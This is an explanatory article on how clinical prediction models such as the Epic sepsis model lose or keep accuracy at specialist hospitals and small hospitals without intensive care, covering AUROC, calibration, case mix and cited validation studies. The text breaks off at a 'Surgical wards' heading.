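# How clinical prediction models perform at specialist hospitals and at small hospitals without intensive care

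## Prediction models, hospitals and the measures of performance

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the chance of a particular event, such as death, readmission, a dangerous worsening on the ward, or sepsis, the organ failure that can follow a severe infection. Hospitals use the estimates mostly to decide which patient a nurse or doctor should see next. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive software inside their electronic health records, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, and 80% of those hospitals had models from the company that sold them the record system. Many hospitals therefore run a model built on other hospitals' patients, most often those of large general or academic hospitals. The same model may be used in a cancer centre, a maternity hospital or a rural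 hospital with a dozen beds, where its accuracy can differ a good deal from its accuracy in the hospitals where it was built.

### From patient record to alert

The traditional form of such a model is logistic regression. The developers give each predictor (age, say, or heart rate) a weight, multiply the patient's value by that weight, and add up the products together with a constant. Statisticians call the sum the linear predictor. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, give the formula that turns it into a risk:

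risk = exp(linear predictor) / (1 + exp(linear predictor))

A linear predictor of −3 gives a risk of 4.7%, and one of −1 gives 27%. Newer models replace this weighted sum with a more complicated function, but they still turn a patient's data into a single number.

One example is version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a large vendor of hospital record software, released in 2022. By August 2025, about 731 hospitals were using it, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model adds the outputs of many small decision trees to produce one score. Its inputs, which Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) list in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication, procedures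 and earlier use of the hospital. The software computes a new score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. The hospital chooses a threshold, and when a score reaches it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. The score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

### Measuring performance

Developers usually begin with internal validation, a test on patients from the same population that supplied the development data. External validation tests the model on patients from a hospital that supplied no development data. The testers apply the model as its developers specified it, without refitting, and compare its predictions with the patients' actual outcomes. Riley and colleagues distinguish tests at similar hospitals, which check whether a result is reproducible, from tests in a deliberately different setting, which check whether the model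 is transportable. A test at a specialist or very small hospital is nearly always a test of transportability.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the Epic sepsis model at one academic and two community hospitals near Boston. They used the general version, with no local training, and hid its scores from the clinical teams. Of 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 involved sepsis, a prevalence of 3.3%. At an alert threshold of 25, the model flagged 650 of the stays with sepsis and missed 399. It also flagged about 3,830 of the 30,902 stays without sepsis. Most of the usual performance measures are ratios of these counts.

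| Measure | Meaning | Numerical illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags | 650 of 1,049, or 62% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged | About 27,070 of 30,902, or 87.6% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged patients who have the outcome | 650 of about 4,480, or 14.5% |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | Chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | 0.86, or the right order in 86 of 100 such pairs |
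| AUPRC | Area under the curve that plots PPV against sensitivity at every threshold; guessing scores about the prevalence | 0.24 in the test by Dutta and colleagues, where guessing would score about 0.03 |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies | Of 200 patients with a predicted risk of 5%, about 10 should have the outcome |

PPV and AUPRC depend heavily on how common the outcome is, while AUROC does not depend on it directly. Dutta and colleagues tested the Epic model across the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts, where sepsis occurred in 3.9% of encounters at the academic centres and 0.9% at two very small rural hospitals. AUROC was nearly the same, at 0.88 and 0.89, but AUPRC was 0.25 at the academic centres and 0.12 at the small hospitals. This was not an external validation, because the team had trained the model on the system's own patients.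 Some researchers advise against AUROC for rare outcomes because it hides the burden of false alarms. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject this advice because AUROC measures only ranking, whereas AUPRC mixes ranking with prevalence and has no clear interpretation. Their argument is persuasive for comparisons between hospitals, since a lower AUPRC at a site where the outcome is rarer may reflect only that difference in prevalence. They add that a high AUROC does not by itself make a model useful.

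Whether performance is calculated per stay or per hour matters as much as the choice of measure. The AUROC of 0.86 near Boston treats each stay as one case and uses its highest score or, for patients with sepsis, the highest score in the eight hours before onset. Tuttle and colleagues also tested whether each hourly score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. AUROC fell to 0.62 and PPV to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Short stays make the per-stay figures look better because a patient who goes home after five hours has had little time to trigger a false alert. This may partly explain a good per-stay result at a small hospital with many short visits.

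A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from an ovarian tumour model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, yet the model would then advise against major surgery for a woman who almost certainly has cancer. Two measures summarise the common calibration faults. The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of events that occurred divided by the number predicted. The calibration slope is the factor by which the spread of the linear predictor needs to change; a slope below 1 means that high risks are too high and low risks too low. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a ratio of 0.65 and a slope of 0.50 for a model of death from COVID-19 tested on 24 patient groups in 16 countries. The model predicted about three deaths for every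 two that occurred, and its risks were far too extreme. Net benefit, a measure of clinical usefulness, weighs missed cases against false alarms, which none of these other measures do.

### Specialist hospitals and small hospitals

Wynants, Kent and colleagues (2019), in *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, examined 50 cardiovascular models built on data from several centres. The publications for 23 of them did not describe the type of hospital. Of the other 27 models, 13 used data only from tertiary or academic centres, which take the most complex referrals, and two used data only from community hospitals.

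Specialist hospitals admit patients by disease, age or procedure, and referral further shapes their population. Wynants and colleagues point out that patients without the disease may have been referred because they had many risk factors for it, which distorts the weights in a model built on their data. In an ovarian cancer study across 17 centres, 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. Cancer treatment also disturbs blood counts, which sepsis models use as signs of infection. In children's hospitals, normal heart rate and blood pressure depend on the patient's age. Orthopaedic hospitals treat many fairly healthy people having planned surgery. Heart hospitals monitor patients closely and so collect a lot of data on each one, whereas psychiatric hospitals take few blood tests and measure vital signs less often. Pregnancy shifts several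 normal values, and clinicians have developed separate warning scores for pregnant and postpartum women. *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection* (2022) compares three of these with scores for general wards.

Development and test data often leave out the kinds of patients that specialist hospitals treat. Dutta and colleagues studied only adults and excluded direct admissions to psychiatry. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts deterioration on general wards. The study excluded adults who stayed only in labour and delivery. It included obstetric patients who spent time on an ordinary ward, but they are a different group from the patients of a maternity hospital.

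The best-documented small hospitals are the critical access hospitals of the United States, a legal category that covers over 1,300 hospitals. The Flex Monitoring Team's *The Flex Program* lists the criteria: a rural location, usually more than 35 miles from the next hospital, at most 25 inpatient beds, emergency care around the clock, and an average acute stay of 96 hours or less. Many have fewer than 25 beds. *Obstetric care in rural critical access hospitals* (2025) found a median of 12.5 acute beds in a survey of 34 Montana hospitals without obstetric units, all but one of them critical access hospitals.

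Some small hospitals have an intensive care unit, but many do not, and the term covers different arrangements. *Intensive Care in Critical Access Hospitals* (2014), an older survey from the Sheps Center, found that two-thirds of respondents provided intensive care in a separate unit, while the rest used ordinary acute beds in various arrangements. Most had monitors and breathing support, but few had the other specialised devices found in a large unit. Newborn intensive care is scarcer still. *Local availability of neonatal intensive care at rural hospitals with childbirth services* (2025) found it on site at only 5 of 89 such hospitals, and every critical access hospital in the survey was at least 30 miles from it. Small hospitals therefore send their sickest patients elsewhere, and their records for these patients often end at transfer.

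### Why models fail to transport

Poor performance at new sites is an old problem for clinical prediction models. Homer Warner's probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, built in 1961, failed on data from elsewhere. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) divides the causes into experimental sources, which are errors in building or applying a model, and inherent sources, which are real differences between sites.

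Overfitting, the most familiar error, occurs when a model relies on patterns that arose by chance in the development data. Another error is an information leak. If developers use septic patients' records up to the onset of sepsis but everyone else's up to discharge, the model can identify patients who escaped sepsis by signs of approaching discharge, such as coming off a ventilator. It has no such clue when used at the bedside. A third error is mismatched definitions. In 2021, a team at Michigan Medicine tested the first Epic sepsis model and measured an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on the product's fact sheet, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Lasko and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap to the Michigan team's more careful definition of sepsis.

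The last error on their list is using a model to answer a question it wasn't built for. A 1997 model predicted whether pneumonia patients would survive with usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know who could safely go home. The model rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care, where they did well. At a small hospital without intensive care, that prediction could be wrong even for asthma patients who are kept in the hospital.

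The inherent differences would remain even if every developer worked perfectly. Causes of disease, such as diet, age and exposure to medicines, vary from place to place, and so do the resulting diseases. Hospitals also differ in how they observe patients, which measurements they take, and when. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when a patient is getting worse, so whether a patient has a result is itself informative, which is called informative missingness. Churpek and colleagues allowed for it by discarding lactate values after 24 hours. At a hospital that tests everybody on arrival, or cannot run the test at night, the presence or absence of a result has a different meaning.

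Lasko and colleagues suspect that inherent differences cause many of the failures, but they know of no experiment that measured what share. In one case, a difference in recording alone raised a model's error rate sharply. The model, which read retinal scans, had an error rate of 5.5% on its own test set and 46% on images from another type of scanner. Its developers reduced the error on the new scanner to 3% by retraining only the part that turned raw images into a map of tissue layers, without changing the part that recognised disease.

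One difference between a hospital about to import a model and the hospitals where it was developed may be case mix, meaning the ages, diagnoses, severity and other illnesses of their patients. AUROC tends to be lower when patients are more alike. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first Epic model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

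Prevalence may also change. In the four US health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, sepsis incidence ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. Each system had already trained the model further on its own data, but the score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases still varied from 14 to 37.

The recorded outcome can differ even when the patients are identical. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same encounters and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. The problem is greater for deterioration models. Churpek and colleagues, like many others, count a transfer to intensive care as an event, which a hospital without an intensive care unit cannot record in the same way.

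The available measurements vary even among large organisations. Of the three health systems in which Churpek and colleagues tested their model, one often lacked detailed white blood cell counts, another lacked notes on mental status, and the third had fewer records of breathing rate.

History length, the last of the five, is how far back a patient's record at the hospital goes when the model makes its prediction. The Epic model uses earlier diagnoses and visits as inputs, and a patient whom another hospital referred last week may have neither on file.

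### How much accuracy models lose

The broadest estimate comes from intensive care. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) found 572 studies that used machine learning to predict acute deterioration in adult intensive care patients. Only 84 of them (14.7%) tested a model at a hospital outside the development data. In those tests, AUROC fell by an average of 0.037 (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). At that average loss, a model that had ranked the patient who deteriorated above the one who did not in 85 of 100 random pairs would do so in about 81. The change varied widely, from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of tests and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%.

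Some of the average loss may have little to do with the change of hospital. Where a study compared several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one that did best in internal testing, and part of such an algorithm's lead is usually due to chance and disappears on new data. Other features of the evidence suggest that the average understates the problems at unusual hospitals. Two public US databases, MIMIC and eICU, supplied data for 70 of the 84 studies, and 36 used no other data. The analysis covers only AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, but calibration usually suffers more than ranking when a model is used at a new hospital. Every patient was an adult in an intensive care unit, where monitoring is close, so the analysis provides little evidence about hospitals without such units and none about children.

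### Why no validation is final

Good performance in one external test does not guarantee good performance at the next hospital. Van Calster and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model is never validated once and for all, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. Across the 24 tests of the COVID-19 model, the pooled AUROC was 0.77, but the range to expect at a new site was 0.63 to 0.87 for the AUROC and 0.23 to 1.89 for the observed-to-expected ratio. A hospital at the low end of the second range would see fewer than a quarter of the predicted deaths, and one at the high end almost twice as many as predicted.

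Predictions also become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE, a model of death after heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 5.6% in Britain and Ireland in 2001, when 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died. Its AUROC showed no steady decline over those years, so a hospital that monitored only how well the model ranked patients would have missed the growing gap between predicted and actual deaths. Using a model successfully can also make its predictions less accurate, because when staff act on its alerts and prevent some of the events, patients' outcomes no longer match the data used to develop it.

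Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results across tens of varied and recent sites would be an important reassurance, though still no guarantee for a new one. They advise running a local validation study before using a model and continuing to monitor it afterwards. They cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group. The two critical access hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study together recorded 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months, under the broadest of the three definitions, so a single small hospital might need a year or more to collect enough.

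## How a different patient mix changes a model's accuracy

A model's AUROC can fall at a new hospital even when every weight in the model is right for the patients there. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and similar patients are harder to rank. For example, a model might predict ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke from age and diabetes status. In a general practice, diabetes helps separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones, but in a diabetes clinic everyone has the disease, so the model can rank patients only by age. Its AUROC will usually be lower there, even if its predicted risks are exactly right.

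### Why a narrower spread of risk lowers AUROC

For logistic regression, a short formula gives the size of the effect. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, worked out the AUROC of a predictor that follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution both in patients with the outcome and in patients without it. Let that predictor be the linear predictor, with the same standard deviation s in both groups. If the model is correct, each extra unit of the linear predictor raises the log-odds of the outcome by exactly one. Two bell curves of equal width meet that condition only when their centres lie s² apart. The difference between a random patient with the outcome and a random patient without it then averages s² and has a standard deviation of s√2. The chance that this difference is above zero is the AUROC:

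AUROC = Φ(s² / (s√2)) = Φ(s/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The AUROC is 0.90 with s = 1.8 and 0.76 with s = 1.0, although the model's weights are the same and equally correct in both cases. If the patients without the outcome centre on a linear predictor of −3, a risk of 4.7%, about two-thirds of them have risks between 0.8% and 23% at s = 1.8, and between 1.8% and 12% at s = 1.0. The narrower range gives the model much less information for ranking them.

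The formula does not include prevalence, so two hospitals with the same s have the same AUROC even if the outcome is five times as common at one of them. A sicker patient mix lowers the AUROC mainly when the healthiest patients are missing, because their absence narrows the spread.

Real data loosely fit this pattern. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, a meta-analysis of tests of ten-year heart-risk models, found that AUROC tended to be higher in studies whose patients varied more in age and total cholesterol, and lower in studies whose patients were older on average. The studies with the most varied patients had the highest AUROCs among women, but the reviewers saw no such trend among men.

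### Prognosis and diagnosis

In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2025) argues that how a change in case mix affects calibration depends on whether the predictors cause the outcome or the outcome causes the predictors. By his definition, a change in case mix makes the causes more or less common but leaves the process that leads from cause to effect the same.

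In prognosis, the predictors usually come before the outcome, as when age and cholesterol contribute to a future heart attack. A hospital with older patients has a different distribution of predictors, but a 70-year-old with a given cholesterol level has the same risk there as anywhere else. Calibration depends only on that risk, so a model that predicts it correctly stays calibrated. AUROC can change because it depends on how the predictors are distributed among patients with and without the outcome, and that distribution changes with the patient mix. Van Amsterdam gives a diabetes clinic as one example.

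In diagnosis, the disease causes the findings. A heart attack, for example, causes chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing. Heart attacks are more common among patients in a cardiac unit than in a general practice, but patients having one show the same range of tracings in both places. The range is also the same in both places for patients not having one. A model's sensitivity and specificity at every threshold therefore stay the same, and so does its AUROC. However, a model developed in the general practice would predict risks that are too low in the cardiac unit, because the same tracing more often comes from a patient having a heart attack there.

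Van Amsterdam illustrates both cases with simulated patients in a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital. In the prognostic simulation, the average risk is one in three in both the general practice and the hospital, but the hospital patients' risks lie closer together. His settings imply an AUROC of about 0.65 in the general practice and 0.61 in the hospital, while a well-calibrated model stays calibrated. In the diagnostic simulation, a single test result averages 0 in healthy people and 1 in ill people, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The AUROC is 0.76 in all three settings, but calibration changes. In the screening programme, 20% of people are ill, and a model developed there predicts a 20% risk for a person with a result of 0.5. In the hospital, where half are ill, the correct risk for that result is 50%.

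He also checked the theory against a public registry of cardiovascular models, using 1,170 external validations of 342 models. For each validation, he calculated the change in AUROC as a fraction of the amount by which the model's original AUROC exceeded 0.5. The variance of this change was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1), as the theory predicts. However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models. The registry also had no usable figures on calibration, so he could not test that half of the theory.

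### Where the assumptions break

The result for prognosis holds only if the causal direction is right, the model's risks are correct for every kind of patient, and the new hospital treats no kind of patient that was absent from the development data. A model whose risks are wrong only for people over 90 will look well calibrated at a hospital with few of them and poorly calibrated at a geriatric hospital. The theory does not cover a children's hospital that uses a model developed on adults.

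Care must also be equally effective at both hospitals, and any important risk factor that the model leaves out must be about as common at each. These conditions often don't hold. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* describes a prognostic model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. In a second group of 100 patients, where the complication was rarer, AUROC was almost unchanged (0.72, against 0.71 in the development group), but the patients' odds of the complication were only about a third of those predicted. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts for prognosis. With 25 cases, the AUROC is very uncertain (0.58 to 0.83), but the overestimate of risk is too large to be explained by chance.

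Referral to specialist hospitals causes a different problem for diagnostic models. Doctors refer people because of their symptoms, so patients without the disease at these hospitals look more like patients with it than healthy people in a general practice do, and the AUROC falls. Van Amsterdam acknowledges that systematic reviews of diagnostic models find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, a pattern researchers call the spectrum effect.

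Many models also use both causes and effects of the outcome as predictors. The inputs of the Epic sepsis model include age and earlier diagnoses, which influence the risk of sepsis, and vital signs and laboratory values, which sepsis alters. For such a model, the theory does not guarantee that either calibration or AUROC will stay stable when the patient mix changes. The same is true when a predictor and the outcome share a cause, as yellow fingers and lung cancer do, since smoking causes both.

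Even so, the theory suggests that if a model's AUROC and calibration both stay the same across external validations, the most likely reason is that the hospitals have similar patients. Van Amsterdam considers a change in only one of them stronger evidence of robustness, because it shows that the patients differed. A drop in a prognostic model's AUROC is not necessarily a reason to refit it, but a clear loss of calibration needs an explanation.

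### Telling a harder patient mix from a wrong model

A hospital that finds a low AUROC needs to know whether its patients are hard to rank or the model's weights are wrong for them. The simplest check is to compare the standard deviation of the linear predictor at the two hospitals. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* reverses the formula above to estimate the spread of risk from a published AUROC. An AUROC of 0.85 implies an s of about 1.47. When the outcome is rare, nearly all patients lack it, so a hospital can estimate its own s from all its patients before it has collected any outcomes.

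*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes two benchmark values that make the check more exact. The model-based AUROC is the value to expect at the new hospital if every predicted risk is correct. The refitted AUROC is the value after statisticians re-estimate the model's weights from the new hospital's patients. Suppose a model had an AUROC of 0.90 at the development hospital and 0.75 at a specialist hospital. If the model-based AUROC at the specialist hospital is 0.76, the patient mix accounts for nearly all of the loss. If it is 0.88, something in the model is wrong for these patients. A refitted AUROC well above 0.75 would then suggest that the weights are wrong, while one close to 0.75 would suggest that the predicted risks are too extreme but in roughly the right order. At a hospital with few events, refitting overfits the weights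 and makes the AUROC too high, so the model-based value is the safer benchmark.

A membership model is a second model that measures how different two patient groups are by estimating, from a patient's data, whether the patient belongs to the development group or the validation group. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the groups are indistinguishable, and one near 1 means that they barely overlap. Moser, Reinikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Mortality prediction in intensive care units including premorbid functional status improved performance*, used this method on 61,224 patients in intensive care units in Finland, Estonia and Switzerland. They left out one unit at a time and compared it with the rest. The membership AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.96, and the two units above 0.9 were specialised. When they compared time periods, it was only 0.54. The spread of the linear predictor in the left-out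 unit ranged from 0.74 to 1.11 times that in the other units. For a model with an overall AUROC of 0.89, the formula gives an AUROC of a little over 0.8 at the low end of that range.

Moser and colleagues tested a model that predicts death in hospital, so van Amsterdam's theory implies that its calibration should be stable and its AUROC should vary. The results were closer to the reverse. For a new unit, they expected an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.91, but the actual odds of death could be from about 0.7 to 1.6 times the predicted odds. They suggest that differences in resources and quality of care, as well as in case mix, explain the variation between units. A membership model can't detect differences in care or show whether unfamiliar patients are harder to predict.

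Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking external validation for the target population* that membership models have other weaknesses. The usual model can draw only a straight boundary between the two groups of patients, and it learns what separates them, which may have little to do with how typical a patient is. It also needs the development data again for every new hospital. The researchers propose an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the data from them. Because they train it only on development patients, it rebuilds unusual patients' data less accurately, so they use the size of the error to score how far a patient is from the development data. The developers can share the trained network without sharing any patient records.

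Researchers tested a weighting method on 10,693 patients at the five Dutch heart hospitals that had performed the most catheter-based aortic valve replacements. About 3.3% of the patients died within 30 days. The researchers built a mortality model on four of the hospitals and tested it on the fifth, leaving out a different hospital each time. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), where lower is better. In four of the five tests, the model did worse at the outside hospital than in internal validation. The researchers then gave more weight to the outside patients who resembled the development patients. The gap shrank or vanished at three of those four hospitals, which suggests that differences between the patient groups had caused it.

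At the fourth hospital, which the study labels Hospital 5, mortality remained lower than at the development hospitals after the weighting. It rose only from 2.7% to 2.8%, compared with 3.4% at the development hospitals. Patients at Hospital 5 were therefore less likely to die than patients with similar recorded characteristics at the development hospitals. Some cause outside the model's predictors must account for this difference, so matching patients on those predictors cannot correct for it.

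The team also split each outside hospital's patients into those similar to the development patients and those dissimilar, meaning the score was above the 90th percentile of the development patients' own scores. The model did markedly worse on the dissimilar patients at all five hospitals. At two hospitals this group was small, and the team suggests using the model there with a filter that withholds predictions for such patients. At the other three it made up a substantial share, so the team recommends adapting the model.

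The comparison probably exaggerates the model's faults. Even a perfect model has a higher Brier score in a group with higher mortality, about 0.03 if every patient's risk is 3% and 0.09 if it is 10%. If the dissimilar patients were also sicker, part of their worse score was unavoidable. The team reports that AUROC also differed between the groups, but AUROC depends on the patients too. The method has not been tested at very small hospitals, and all five hospitals were large centres for the same procedure. Weighting also fails when a hospital has too few patients who resemble those in the development data, which may well happen at a specialist hospital.

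These methods help explain a low AUROC and choose a remedy, but they don't raise it. If a cancer hospital's patients are hard to rank and the AUROC is 0.65, staff will have to work with a model that ranks them poorly, even if its weights are sound.

### The Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals

In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) tested the first version of the Epic sepsis model on more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022 at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common. For *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the results for each hospital from the Lyons team.

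| Hospital | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

At hospitals A and B, where 12% of encounters involved sepsis, the model ranked patients little better than chance. These two hospitals account for most of the correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC, which is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals but about −0.2 without them. Hospital H had a middling sepsis rate and the third-lowest AUROC.

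Prevalence has no direct effect on AUROC, so the sepsis rate is probably a sign of how sick a hospital's other patients are. The Lyons team suggests that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. A patient with heart failure or one recovering from chemotherapy may have a fast heart rate and abnormal blood results without any infection. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* gives some support for this from a single hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Lactate was the only variable with a significant association in all nine services. Statistical significance also depends on the number of patients, so small services would show fewer significant associations even if the variables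 were equally informative.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested the second version prospectively, after local tuning at all four health systems, on 227,091 encounters that began in the emergency department or on a ward. The University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed one large tertiary hospital. Emory Healthcare contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth in Cleveland contributed one large safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little or no insurance.

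| Health system | Share with sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Median number of scores per patient | AUROC per stay | AUROC per score, for sepsis later in the stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 38.9% | 93 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 44.2% | 83 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Emory | 3.7% | 71.5% | 16 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 60.3% | 11 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

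The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites, a gap of 0.19, compared with a gap of 0.10 for the new version. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because no site ran the new version untuned.

Wong and colleagues offer several explanations for the remaining gap. Sepsis that begins before a patient arrives may be easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long, complicated stay. The model also performed worse at the tertiary centres, where patients stayed longer and sepsis was more common. Finally, on the developer's advice, the team discarded first-hour scores for patients who had no blood count yet, and excluded those who developed sepsis in that hour. This removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan but only 9.8% at Emory, so the prediction task differed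 between the sites.

Short stays also inflate the per-stay figures, and half of the patients without sepsis at Emory and MetroHealth left within about five hours. When the team evaluated each score separately, by whether sepsis followed at any later point in the stay, Emory's AUROC fell to 0.76, below Oregon's 0.79. MetroHealth still had the highest AUROC and Michigan the lowest.

### Do these models work best at lower-acuity hospitals?

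The Lyons team concluded that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, according to the University of Michigan. AUROC results from both sepsis studies support this, as do results for the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Patel and colleagues report the index's AUROC at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. It was highest (0.85) at the hospital that sent the smallest share of patients to intensive care (1.3%) and lowest (0.72) at the one that sent the largest share (5.5%).

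Another comparison shows no such advantage. The same index had an AUROC of 0.83 at both the University of Michigan, where 4.5% of patients deteriorated, and Hurley Medical Center, where 2.5% did.

The better results may come from MetroHealth's wide spread of risk rather than its low acuity. Its data include everyone who came to a large emergency department, from people with minor complaints to people in septic shock, and the formula predicts a high AUROC for such a varied group. An orthopaedic hospital that admits fairly healthy people for planned surgery also has low acuity, but its patients are much more alike. A small hospital that transfers its sickest patients early may also lack the high-risk end of the range. Results from large general hospitals with busy emergency departments therefore can't simply be applied to either type of hospital.

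A model can also be more useful at a hospital where its AUROC is lower. At the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 20% of the patients the model flagged at MetroHealth had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon, where the AUROC was lower but sepsis was three times as common.

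## Tests at specialist hospitals and on specialised wards

Researchers have tested prediction models both at separate specialist hospitals and on specialised wards of general hospitals. A cancer ward shares its laboratory, record system and emergency team with the rest of the hospital, so if a model does worse there, the most likely cause is the patients or their treatment. At a separate cancer hospital, the codes in the records, the tests doctors order and the rules for moving a patient to intensive care may differ too. Results from a ward may therefore understate the loss of accuracy at a specialist hospital.

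### Nine services in one hospital

Son Llàtzer, a 450-bed general hospital in Palma de Mallorca, developed a sepsis model called BIAlert from its own 2014–2018 patient records. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compares 61 vital signs, blood results and other measurements in patients with and without sepsis, separately for nine services. Even within this one hospital, the share of measurements that differed significantly varied widely by service. It was high in the emergency department (95.1%), general surgery (91.8%) and oncology (85.2%), and low in infectious diseases (42.6%), gastroenterology (41.0%) and intensive care (37.7%).

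Even apart from differences in case numbers, it makes medical sense that these measurements dropped out. White cell count, a standard sign of infection, did not separate the two groups in oncology, where chemotherapy lowers it, or in infectious diseases, pulmonology and intensive care. C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, did not help in infectious diseases or intensive care, where many patients have inflammation anyway. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades consciousness, was not significantly linked with sepsis across the whole hospital but was in eight of the nine services. Pooling very different patients can hide a link that holds in most services.

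The team also compared BIAlert with three bedside rules. SIRS counts abnormal values of temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white cell count. NEWS, the National Early Warning Score, adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The third rule, qSOFA, counts low blood pressure, fast breathing and confusion.

| AUROC for sepsis | BIAlert | SIRS | NEWS | qSOFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 0.975 | 0.867 | 0.792 | 0.631 |
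| Surgical wards | 0.945 | 0.745 | 0.617 | 0.514 |
| Other medical wards | 0.880 | 0.699 | 0.647 | 0.539 |
| Intensive care | 0.857 | 0.569 | 0.459 | 0.459 |

Patients in intensive care often have failing organs whether or not they have sepsis, and NEWS and qSOFA ranked them slightly less accurately than chance. SIRS did little better than chance in intensive care, even though the hospital's definition of sepsis favoured it by requiring at least two SIRS criteria.

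BIAlert's reported figures need some discounting. Its overall sensitivity (83.6%), specificity (91.6%) and PPV (73%) are consistent only if about 21% of the test episodes involved sepsis, about four times the hospital's actual rate of 5.4%. At 5.4%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 36%. The intensive care figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the test episodes there involved sepsis, which left few patients without sepsis for comparison, and the confidence interval for the intensive care AUROC runs from 0.75 to 0.95. BIAlert was also trained on data from the hospital's own intensive care patients, an advantage that an imported model lacks.

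### Surgical wards

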